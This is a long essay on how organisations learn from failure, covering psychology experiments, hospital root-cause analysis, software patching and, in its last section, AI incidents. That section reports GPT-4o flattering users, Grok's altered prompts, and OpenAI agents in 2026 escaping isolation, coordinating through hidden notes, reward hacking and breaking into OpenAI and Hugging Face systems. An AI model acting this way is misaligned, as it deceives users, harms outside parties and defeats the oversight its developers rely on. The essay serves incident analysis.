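Spiller then gave the symbol task to 395 people without feedback, so nobody could learn the answers. After they had finished, he randomly labeled each person a success or a failure. The "successes" scored 86% and the "failures" 11%. When he used different symbols, which led people to pick the same one both times, the original effect reversed, and people who received real feedback seemed to learn less from success.

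In their *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure”*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach said that consistency can explain the results of some tasks but not of theirs, because that explanation requires people to stick to their first intuition when they should be updating it. But Spiller's explanation only requires that some people missed the lesson, and many clearly did.

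Keith's experiment in which people could lose money is harder for Spiller to explain. The average score was about 75%, compared with 70% when people could gain money. In Spiller's model, people therefore learned 49% of the answers instead of 40%, which should have narrowed the gap from 37 points to about 31, but it narrowed to 9. For the model to explain this, people would also have had to guess much less consistently when they could lose money, and it isn't obvious why they would.

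The dispute is unresolved, so the 21-point gap is a poor measure of how much failure harms learning. The telemarketers' average of 55% across both groups is more informative. It suggests they learned little from either kind of feedback, even about their own work.

Failure looks more useful when researchers compare it with something other than success. In Fishbach's review, people who tried to answer a question before seeing the answer learned more than people who saw the question and answer together. *Real-time cognitive-affective dynamics of failure feedback in a technology-based learning task* reports that, after a mistake, learners were more likely to get the next item right if they received feedback than if they received none.

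### Expecting too much from failure

People overestimate how much others learn from failure. *The exaggerated benefits of failure* (Eskreis-Winkler et al., 2024) reports 11 studies in which people predicted what would happen after a failure. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn't Romanticize Failure* (2024), participants thought that 58% of law graduates who had failed the bar exam would pass on their second try, but 35% did. Participants also expected an overdose to make people addicted to opioids more likely to enter treatment, but it made them less likely to do so.

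The bar exam figures don't show that the graduates failed to learn. People who fail the first time are weaker candidates on average, so many would fail again even after improving a great deal. Another study comes closer to measuring learning. Cancer nurses took a two-option quiz, heard which answers they had got wrong, and took a second test. Other nurses predicted that about 86% would get the answer right on the second test, but only about half did. Spiller's objection may apply to the reason for the low score, but the nurses who made the predictions still overestimated how well others in their profession would do.

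Another experiment suggests that calling a result a failure raises people's expectations of improvement. Participants read that a student had scored 219 out of 300 on a licensing exam for teachers. Those who knew that 219 was a failing score expected too much improvement on the next attempt, while those who saw only the number did not. The same effect may explain why outsiders feel confident that a company must have learned from an accident.

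Failure can still help some people. Kellogg Insight cites a study in which scientists who narrowly missed an important grant later had more success than those who narrowly won it.

### Near misses that feel like successes

The participants in all these experiments knew that they had failed, but after a near miss, people may not think of the event as a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped disaster by luck. Participants rated the manager who escaped disaster by luck about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both well above the one who failed.

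In a second experiment, participants decided whether a Mars rover should drive on through a likely sandstorm, which had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier storms that the rover had survived. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011 that about three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

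Dillon and Tinsley found that people who had read about the earlier storms felt safer but did not estimate a suitably lower chance of failure, so a revised estimate did not explain their decision to drive on. Such a revision might have been reasonable, because a rover with a 40% chance of failure in each storm would survive three storms only about 22% of the time.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found the same pattern when people imagined deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, or keep an oil rig running as a storm approached. The pattern reversed, and people took more precautions, when the story presented the earlier event as a disaster that had almost happened. For example, if a row of trees stops a mudslide just above a house, the owner can conclude that the house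 is well protected or that only the trees saved it. On PreventionWeb, the researchers call a near miss interpreted the first way "resilient" and one interpreted the second way "vulnerable".

These decisions were hypothetical, but airlines' accident records show a similar difference between obvious and less obvious dangers. The wording of an incident report could therefore affect whether anyone acts on it. For example, a report could describe the same event as "the backup valve worked" or "one valve was left between us and an explosion."

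A near miss is one kind of lucky success, in which a poor decision turns out well. In *Learning in a noisy world*, Chen, Jeong and Rigolizzo (2026) showed 412 people the same message asking a seller for a discount. They told half that it had worked and half that it had not. On a five-point scale, those told it had worked rated the message as more informative about how to negotiate (3.46 against 2.71), and they were also more certain that they knew the reason for the result. This was a pilot study of people's beliefs, and it did not test whether lucky successes lead them to learn less. If the same tendency holds for repairs, an engineer who makes the wrong repair and then sees no accident for a year will be too confident that it worked.

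### Causes that are not on the list

Many people looking for the cause of a failure start from a list of possible causes. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested the danger of relying on such a list in *Fault Trees* (1978). They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine faults, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants estimated how often each branch was to blame, and attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems".

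Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had given about 39% in total. The second group should have moved all of that to "all other problems", bringing it to about 47%, but they put it at about 14%. They had hardly noticed the missing causes, even though drivers are familiar with the ignition. Experienced mechanics also gave "all other problems" much less than they should have.

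Suppose investigators working from the shortened list have ruled out the fuel system and other engine faults, leaving only the battery and "all other problems". By the first group's estimates, there is now about a 36% chance that the battery is to blame. Investigators who had assigned only a 14% chance to causes off the list would put it at about 75%. Each cause they correctly rule out makes them more confident in those left on the list, even if the true cause was never on it.

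Edward Hirt and John Castellan (1988) later suggested that people who see no branch for the ignition may count some ignition faults under the battery or the engine. This would explain part of the missing 33 points, and for a mechanic it might do no harm, because checking the battery could lead to the ignition anyway. Checking the listed causes helps less when the missing ones belong to a different field. For example, checking every item in the Therac-25's safety analysis could not have led anyone to the typing fault.

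Knowing the outcome also distorts the search for causes. Fischhoff (1975) asked people to read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Those who were not told the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%. Those who were told that the British had won said that, from the same account, the probability had been about 57%. This hindsight bias can make an investigator think that a cause was obvious and look no further than the person who missed it. Outcome bias affects how people judge the decision itself. Baron and Hershey (1988) described a surgeon's decision to perform a risky heart operation, and participants rated the decision as better if the patient lived, although the surgeon had known the same odds in both cases. An organisation that judges its staff this way will examine a bad decision after a disaster and overlook the same decision when it turns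 out well.

### Reviews that improve performance

Most participants in the experiments described so far had to learn on their own. Armies, airlines and hospitals often have people review an exercise together, asking what happened, why, and what to do differently. People seldom ask these questions unprompted. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach cite an experiment in which only 18% of students considered, without being prompted, how a task they had just finished could have gone differently. In another experiment, people who had to think about how they could have done better on a set of anagrams improved on the next set.

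Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi (2005) tested structured reviews in the Israeli army. Two companies of soldiers did navigation exercises and held a review after each day's training. One company discussed only its mistakes, and the other discussed its successes too. Both learned, but the second company improved more. Its soldiers could ask whether they had found a checkpoint by navigating well or by luck, which a review of failures alone would leave out. With only two companies, a better commander could explain some of the difference. The study also doesn't measure how well either company would have done without reviews.

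Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined the studies that did make that comparison in a meta-analysis of 46 samples with 2,136 people. They found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. The average difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which would put a typical debriefed participant ahead of about 75% of those without a debrief, instead of 50%. The 25% probably refers to this change in rank, and does not mean that debriefed teams made a quarter fewer mistakes. The effect is large for something as simple as a conversation, and a bigger meta-analysis by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021) found a slightly larger one.

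These results contradict the view that people can't learn from their failures. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's participants received one word of feedback and had to work out the rest alone, whereas people in a debrief get an explanation, time to think, and colleagues who may remember what they have forgotten. Keith's experiment, in which people did better after failure once they saw the correct answer, also suggests that people can learn from failure.

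### From short tasks to rare accidents

Someone who guesses a symbol wrongly with a few cents at stake may stop paying attention, but people who investigate an air crash are unlikely to. Keith and colleagues doubt that such a guess counts as a failure, since nobody could have known better. Engineers usually believed in the design that failed, and people learn more readily from mistakes they made with confidence. Experts are also less discouraged by criticism than beginners. But an engineer may lose a career over a fatal mistake, and so has a much stronger reason to avoid thinking about it than someone who gets a quiz question wrong.

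Accidents also differ from quizzes in how much people can learn from a failure. When failures are rare, engineers learn far more from one failure than from one more success, as Petroski argued about bridges. People don't always see this, even in a simple game. Fishbach describes a game with three boxes, which contain a gain of 80 cents, a gain of 20 cents and a loss of 20 cents. Before choosing a box, players can learn either where the loss is or where the small gain is. A player who avoids the loss and picks randomly between the other boxes wins 50 cents on average, while one who avoids the small gain wins only 30 cents. About a third of players still chose to learn where the small gain was.

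The debriefing studies are probably the least reliable guide to rare accidents, because their participants could soon try the task again. A soldier who draws the wrong lesson from an exercise gets lost again the next day and can correct it, but engineers who misdiagnose a rare accident don't find out so quickly. Most debriefs also cover tasks that an instructor already understands, whereas the Comet investigators had no instructor to ask. The experiments on near misses and fault trees are closer to an investigator's situation, because participants had to judge a danger or a cause without learning later whether they were right.

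Few of these experiments followed anyone long enough to test the fourth step, whether people keep a cause from returning when staff leave and designs change.

The result about watching other people fail may apply well to accidents, if it holds up against Spiller's criticism. Someone watching has less pride at stake than the person who failed. Independent accident boards already have this advantage when they look for a cause, because their investigators did not build the machine.

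## Root-cause analysis put to the test in hospitals and software security

Hospitals and software companies often carry out a root-cause analysis after a serious failure. Researchers have counted the investigators' recommendations and how often the same failures happened again. These counts are mainly evidence about the last two of the four steps, removing a cause and keeping it removed.

### Why hospitals borrowed the method

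Doctors used to study errors mainly through statistics. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has collected data on major transfusion errors since the mid-1970s, according to Wald and Shojania's *Root Cause Analysis*. Statistics work for fairly common complications, but a hospital that operates on the wrong leg once in three years has too few cases to analyze this way. Reformers therefore turned to aviation and nuclear power, where investigators study single events in depth. In the mid-1990s the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced root-cause analysis to medicine. Since 1997, the Joint Commission has required a root-cause analysis after the most serious events.

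A decade later, *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Root Cause Analysis in Medicine* (Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost, 2008) reported that the VA had completed more than 7,000 analyses. Experts estimated that each took 20 to 90 hours of staff time, which puts the total for the VA alone between 140,000 and 630,000 hours. Yet Wu and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study of whether the method reduced risk, and hospital teams rarely checked whether the risk had fallen.

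One of their cases began when a nurse connected a tube of painkilling drugs to a patient's vein instead of the epidural space around the spinal cord, a mistake that can kill. The hospital's investigators found flaws in the design of the epidural catheter but thought they had no power to change it, so they recommended retraining staff to use it. The US Pharmacopeia, which tracked medication errors, had received 1,600 reports of the same misconnection since 1999. More than 6,000 American hospitals used this kind of pain relief, and Wu and colleagues argued that changing the device would work better than trying to retrain staff at all of them. No single hospital could have fixed this whole class of error, but in 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for epidural connectors that do not fit intravenous lines.

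### Weak and strong remedies

Safety engineers rank remedies by how much they rely on people to remember and do the right thing. They prefer to design the hazard out. If they can't, they put a physical guard around it, and as a last resort they warn people about it. The best-known version of this ranking for hospitals is in *RCA2* ("root cause analysis and actions"), guidance from 2015 that the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, now publishes. Under the guidance, teams should recommend at least one remedy from the top two levels of the ranking and measure whether it worked.

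| Strength | Typical remedies | For the misconnected tube |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Changes to equipment or buildings that make the error hard or impossible, simpler processes | A connector that does not fit an intravenous line |
| Intermediate | Checklists, lighter workloads, better software, training in a simulator | A checklist that the nurse completes at the bedside |
| Weaker | Warnings, double checks, new policies, ordinary training | A label on the tube, or a talk at a staff meeting |

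Most teams choose from the bottom of this table. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) covers 302 analyses conducted at a 750-bed university hospital in New York State between 2001 and 2008. A typical team had six to eight members and met once or twice. Teams proposed remedies in 106 of the analyses. In the rest, they had generally decided that the care met the standard and nothing needed to change.

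The study's breakdown lists 499 remedies from the 106 analyses, though its abstract gives 731. Training made up 20% of the 499, changes to a process 19.6%, and reminders of an existing policy 15.2%. Only 24 remedies changed the physical surroundings and 23 changed a computer system, so more than half of the analyses recommended neither.

After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team wrote that the hospital's counting policy "is effective as written despite this occurrence", blamed human error, and proposed going over the policy again at staff meetings. In another case, two patients on a ward had the same surname and the wrong one received a lung scan. The remedy was to remind staff how to identify patients.

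During those eight years, the hospital investigated 25 cases of objects left inside patients and nine operations or procedures at the wrong place on the body. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that such events kept happening because the remedies were weak. That is plausible, but they had no similar hospital without root-cause analysis for comparison, and with about three left-behind objects a year, a modest improvement would have been hard to see. They also had only the summaries sent to the state, which did not explain how teams chose their remedies.

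Hospitals other than the American one also favor weak remedies. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, graded the recommendations from two years of root-cause analyses at 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong, and most were weak. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on hospital investigations, also found that most recommendations were weak. It found no agreement on how to judge whether a recommendation is effective. This limits what the grades can prove, because they are based on what engineers expect of a remedy and not on its measured effect on patients.

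### Whether patients became safer

Few researchers have looked for that effect. *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (Martin-Delgado et al., 2020) found 21 eligible studies published up to the end of 2018. Only two showed, to some extent, that root-cause analysis had improved safety. Ten identified its recommendations as its main weakness. Martin-Delgado and colleagues concluded that the method is useful for finding causes but not for putting effective measures in place. However, many of the 21 studies had not set out to measure harm to patients, so the lack of results on harm is not evidence that the method failed.

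A later review, *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022), found much more favourable results. It examined ten VA studies in which hospitals had carried out the recommendations, and all ten reported improvement. The studies used past records and measured success in different ways.

Such studies can report an improvement when nothing has changed, because hospitals tend to investigate after an unusually bad period. Suppose that each of 100 wards averages four patient falls a year, with the number varying by chance. In a given year, about five wards will have eight or more falls. If those five investigate but change nothing that matters, they will still average about four falls the next year, and the analysis will appear to have halved the number. Researchers and journals may also be less interested in publishing results about a remedy that did nothing.

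The VA may nevertheless have done better than other hospitals. Its National Center for Patient Safety collects reports from the whole system, and Wu and colleagues say it can enforce a change at every VA hospital or negotiate with a supplier, although it issued only a handful of alerts a year. The ten studies also covered only recommendations that hospitals had put into practice. Estimates of how often they do so range from 45% to 70%, according to *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017).

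### Why teams settle for reminders

Peerally and colleagues think the name "root-cause analysis" is part of the problem, because it suggests that an accident has one root cause, or at most a few. The five whys, with its single chain of questions, can reinforce that impression.

In a case they describe, a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. Staff noticed soon afterwards, and the surgeon safely replaced it. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room, that an assistant had brought in the wrong one, and that the double check had failed. The hospital's action plan included a protocol stressing that the surgeon was responsible for selecting the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens and implanted it in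 another patient.

The first team noticed a condition it could have removed, the second lens in the room, but the remedies asked people to be more careful around it. Peerally and colleagues give several reasons why teams recommend such remedies. Hospital staff usually investigate their own colleagues, with less training than professional accident investigators and a deadline of 45 days in the United States or 60 in Britain. They have working relationships to protect, and sometimes stop at "a cause of mutual convenience". Managers may then treat the finished report as the end of the job.

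Investigators also start with ideas about how accidents happen. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009) compared eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight were based on the assumption that accidents result from sometimes complicated chains of causes, and the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions in their manual. An investigator whose manual doesn't cover purchasing decisions is unlikely to examine who bought the catheter, much as people in the fault-tree experiment hardly noticed that the ignition was missing from their diagram.

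The following year the same researchers published *What you find is not always what you fix*, based on interviews with 22 Swedish accident investigators from different fields. Many investigations stopped at causes that had a practical remedy. Each team can defend this, because a recommendation that nobody can carry out doesn't protect anyone. But if a thousand hospitals leave the shape of a connector out of their reports because they can't change it, its manufacturer may never learn how often it contributes to accidents.

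### England changes the method

England's National Health Service has moved away from root-cause analysis. Its old rules required further investigation of every serious incident. The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework lets hospitals choose fewer incidents and study them in more depth. Investigators now examine how people, tasks, equipment, surroundings and management affected one another.

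In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared reports from before and after the change at one large mental healthcare provider. The provider had completed 28 comprehensive investigations in a year under the old rules and seven in a year under the new ones. The researchers compared all seven new reports with seven randomly chosen old ones.

The new investigators' work matched the framework more closely. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score rose from 1.14 to 2 for taking a systems approach and from 0.86 to 2 for involving the people affected. The health service had designed the scale for the new kind of report, so the old reports were bound to score lower.

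The remedies changed much less. Challinor and colleagues put 89% of the new remedies and 82% of the old ones in the weakest of three groups, which covers training, policies and similar instructions. A difference that small means little in 14 reports. The new remedies included the advice that staff "should demonstrate in-depth professional curiosity". The new reports recommended about 19 remedies each instead of eight, so they contained slightly more of the stronger ones in total (15 against 10).

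The comparison is not quite fair, because all seven new reports concerned suicides, other non-accidental deaths or homicides, while the old ones also covered a medication error and other less extreme events. A hospital can fit an alarm to the top of a door to prevent a hanging, but most of the reasons a patient is in danger have no engineering fix. The study also didn't measure whether patients were safer afterwards. It suggests that investigators can think about an accident in a new way and still recommend much the same fixes, perhaps because they have no more power over budgets and equipment than before.

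### Patches that leave the flaw in place

Fixes are easier to apply consistently in software than in hospitals, because every copy of a program that installs an update gets the same correction and nobody has to remember it. But the update may still fix only a specific flaw and leave its root cause in place.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Maddie Stone of Project Zero reported that six of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. In the first half of 2022, at least nine of 18 were variants of flaws that had already been patched. In all of 2022, the team counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days, or about 41%. This appears to be the newest such figure, since Google's later yearly reports are mainly about which products attackers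 target and who the attackers are.

A patch can fail in this way when it blocks only the attacker's particular method. For example, a program might copy data to whatever memory address a user supplies, which lets an attacker give an address in a protected area and overwrite what is there. The developer changes the program so that users supply a distance from a fixed starting point instead. The old attack no longer works, but the attacker can work out the distance to the same protected area. The root cause is that users can choose any destination for the data, and this remains true until the program checks that the destination is allowed. An AI developer who blocks one harmful request has a similar problem if a reworded version still gets through.

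Microsoft made almost exactly this mistake in June 2020, when it patched a flaw that attackers had exploited in a Windows printing component. The patch replaced memory addresses with offsets, but Project Zero found that an attacker could still control where the data went. Microsoft fixed the flaw again in January 2021.

Even a complete patch can later be undone. In 2013 Apple properly fixed a flaw in WebKit, the software behind its Safari browser. Three years later, programmers reorganising the code accidentally reintroduced the flaw, and it stayed until early 2022, when Apple learned that attackers were using it. The fix had failed only at the fourth step. Automatically testing each new version against the old attack would probably have caught the flaw, and Stone recommended such tests along with more thorough patches.

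The 41% is the share of zero-days that were variants of earlier flaws, not the share of patches that fail. Developers and researchers published more than 20,000 software flaws in 2022, and 17 of that year's zero-days were variants, so most patches may well have removed their causes. The figure also depends on which attacks people detect and how closely related two flaws must be to count as variants. But attackers choose where to look, and a recent patch shows them where a developer has already made a mistake, whereas a weak bridge doesn't attract heavier lorries. A small share of poor repairs to software can therefore do a lot of damage.

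### Android and memory-safe languages

Many of these flaws are mistakes in managing the computer's memory, which programmers must do themselves in the programming languages C and C++. A mistake can make a program write past the end of the space set aside for some data, or keep using a space after giving it up for something else. An attacker can often use such a mistake to take control of the device. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team each found that about 70% of their serious security flaws were of this kind.

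Memory-safe languages prevent these mistakes. Some, such as Java and Kotlin, manage the memory for the programmer. Rust is fast enough for the inner parts of an operating system. Its compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects code unless it can establish that the code uses memory safely. A programmer who forgets the rule gets an error message before the faulty code can reach a phone.

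Around 2019 the team behind Google's Android operating system began to write more of its new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code alone. In 2019 Android had 223 memory-safety flaws, which made up 76% of its vulnerabilities. By 2022 there were 85, or 35%, and by 2024 there were fewer than 50, or 24%. In November 2025 Google reported that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time. Because the number of memory-safety flaws also fell, an increase in other flaws can't fully explain their smaller share.

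Memory flaws in Android became rarer even though millions of lines of old C and C++ remained in use. Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google explained this in 2024 with an argument much like the theory of reliability growth. They argued that most memory flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix those in older code. In the code they examined, five-year-old code had between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. At that rate, if Android had added no unsafe code after 2019, its 223 flaws would have fallen to between 30 and 66 by 2024. The actual number was under 50. The match is partly luck, since the team still wrote some C and C++, but it suggests that Android benefited mainly because its developers no longer added memory flaws faster than people could remove the old ones.

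Google also made other changes in those years, such as better testing tools and defences that make memory flaws harder to exploit, so the fall over time can't all be due to the languages. Comparing the languages directly gives more convincing evidence. Google estimated that its C and C++ code had historically contained about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. It had found one in about five million lines of Rust. One flaw is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but even if the expected number was between five and six, the most that is reasonably consistent with finding one, Rust would still have about one 900th as many memory-safety flaws per line.

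That one flaw was a near miss. The team found it before the code reached users, and another Android defence would have stopped an attacker from exploiting it. The mistake was in a section marked "unsafe", where Rust allows programmers to switch off some of the checks. Rust also doesn't prevent many other kinds of mistake, such as a program giving a file to the wrong person.

### What the successful fixes had in common

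Android's engineers knew exactly how memory errors let attackers break in, but programmers had known about the problem since at least 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the early internet partly by writing past the end of a program's memory. For most of the next thirty years, developers relied on training, code reviews and testing, which helped, but a single lapse could still introduce another flaw. They could remove the cause only once they had a safe language that was fast and practical enough to use. Google later found that its programmers had to undo changes to Rust code about a quarter as often as changes to C++, so switching also saved them work. Most hospitals have no such incentive to replace a catheter that nurses usually connect correctly.

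A compiler also checks code written by new employees who have never heard of the old flaws, so it helps with the fourth step as well as the third. Similarly, a redesigned connector helps prevent mistakes by a nurse who missed the training. Remedies that rely on people can work too. In the early 2000s, Peter Pronovost, a doctor who co-wrote the 2008 article on root-cause analysis, led a programme in about 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Staff followed a short checklist when they put catheters into large veins, and bloodstream infections fell by up to 66% within 18 months. When England tried a similar programme, infections also fell in units that had not yet started it, so the checklist may not have caused the whole drop in the earlier programme.

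The Michigan units had another advantage over most hospitals that do a root-cause analysis, because they counted infections before and after the change. Android's team could also see within a few years whether flaws were becoming rarer. A hospital that leaves an object inside about three patients a year has too few cases to tell by itself whether a change worked. If it had 13 cases in the four years before a new procedure and six in the four years after, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A hundred hospitals of the same size would have about 310 cases a year between them. If they all made the same change and it halved the risk, they would know within a year.

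## What AI developers did after their own incidents

An AI developer can withdraw a faulty model from every user within about a day, which no airline or hospital could do with a faulty part. Finding and removing the cause is harder. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so when something goes wrong there is usually no faulty line of code to correct, unlike in Safari.

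Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the developers. Companies choose which incidents to publish and which causes to name, and fixes that keep working don't make the news. So the cases can't show how often AI developers fix root causes, but some are detailed enough to show where a particular repair worked or failed.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost everything. Users posted conversations in which it applauded absurd business plans and congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and then restored the previous version.

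In its first post-mortem, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, on 2 May, was more specific. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score, or reward. For this update, the company had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Several other changes may also have contributed, although each had looked beneficial alone.

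Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed before the release that the model seemed slightly off. But the company had no test for flattery, its other tests went well, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the model had just been trained to please users and the trial measured whether they were pleased.

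OpenAI promised to test later models for flattery and to block a release over bad behaviour even if other results were good. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that, in its own tests, the share of flattering answers to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%.

Flattery is hard to remove partly because people like it. Researchers at Anthropic, another AI developer, had reported in 2023 that people sometimes preferred flattering answers to correct ones, so the field already knew that training on users' approval carried this risk. In 2025 Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and that participants trusted the flattering answers more. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many users complained about losing the older model's warmth that the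 company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

By November 2026, at least eight US states had sued OpenAI over harm to children and adults. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the states claim, among other things, that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate. These claims are unproven.

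### Two explanations for Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. Like other chatbots, Grok receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from its operator, along with each user's message. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa.

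The next day xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without a review, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock. The company had faced a similar problem in February, when an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the problem to an update in the software around the model, which gave Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours. Engineers tested the instructions separately and blamed the lines that told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo users' extremist remarks. The company removed the old code and rewrote the prompt.

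The July investigation was better than the one in May, because xAI reproduced the failure and narrowed down its cause. But the May fix guarded against unauthorised changes by employees, and xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. In both cases, a few sentences of instructions changed Grok's public behaviour before anyone at the company noticed. Requiring staff to test every change on realistic posts before release might have caught both problems.

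Within days, users found that xAI's newest model, Grok 4, sometimes said its surname was Hitler. xAI explained that the model, which had no surname, had searched the web for one and found jokes about the earlier incident. Grok 4 also searched for Musk's views when users asked for its own. xAI changed the prompt again. In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk blamed on manipulative questions. A developer can change a prompt in minutes and at almost no cost, so it has little reason to look for a deeper cause each time.

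### Ten weeks of signals at OpenAI

The most fully documented AI incident so far involved agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks over many steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were trying to score well on a test of hacking ability. The company had tried to keep them offline and apart from one another, but they communicated with one another, reached the internet, and broke into computers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

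In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dated the earlier signals and its own responses.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training, stuck on tasks they could not complete, tried to get around their restrictions and left notes for one another | The report mentions no response |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet, and an internal team saw some of this and some of the notes | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July compromise |
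| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could go on |
| 4–6 July | A shared service failed, and investigators found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had found |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the tests |
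| 8 July | Agents used a different flaw to reach the internet and set up a new message board | Nobody noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another security alert | OpenAI stopped the tests and discovered its agents' part in the intrusion |

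The repair of 5 and 6 July was a local patch. It blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. But the agents still had tasks they could not solve and access to a shared service, and nobody was reading what they wrote. They found another route within two days.

People at OpenAI had noticed the agents' messages in late May and again after the alert of 27 June, but the leaders responsible for handling the compromise in July did not know how important the messages were. The warning was also easier to dismiss because the test was meant to see how well agents could hack. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California alleges that the company assumed the activity behind the June alert was part of the test. NASA's engineers had similarly come to accept O-ring damage.

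OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. The June alert does look clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts were false alarms.

### The causes OpenAI named

On the security side, OpenAI blamed previously unknown flaws in another company's software. It had also turned off safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do without them. It had not applied its chain-of-thought monitors to these tests either. Those monitors look for signs of trouble in a model's actions and in its chain of thought, the text it writes as it works through a problem. In an update that August, OpenAI explained that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest.

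The causes in training are harder to establish. OpenAI used AI to review millions of records from past training and tests, and found that training had sometimes rewarded reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer system became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that drove most of the attack.

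The agents also rarely gave up. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If the figures cover the same set of tasks, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one (0.93/198 against 0.07/700). Some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, although the test's designers had not intended any to be.

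OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it thinks this taught others to look for partners when they were supposed to work alone. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote that attacking a real company was outside its task, then went ahead after another agent told it to on a message board. Other agents read the board and declined to take part.

This account is plausible, but the main evidence for it is that the behaviour increased during training and later reappeared in the attack. OpenAI could test it by training a similar model without the rewards for cheating or the training in teamwork, and seeing whether the behaviour still developed. The company has not published such an experiment, and wrote only that the rewarded cheating "may have contributed".

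Two accounts published on the same day also emphasise different motives for the attack. OpenAI described cheating by looking for solutions online as a main motive. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that most of the attack was an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they assumed in their notes that the program would also check how they had obtained it. The program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

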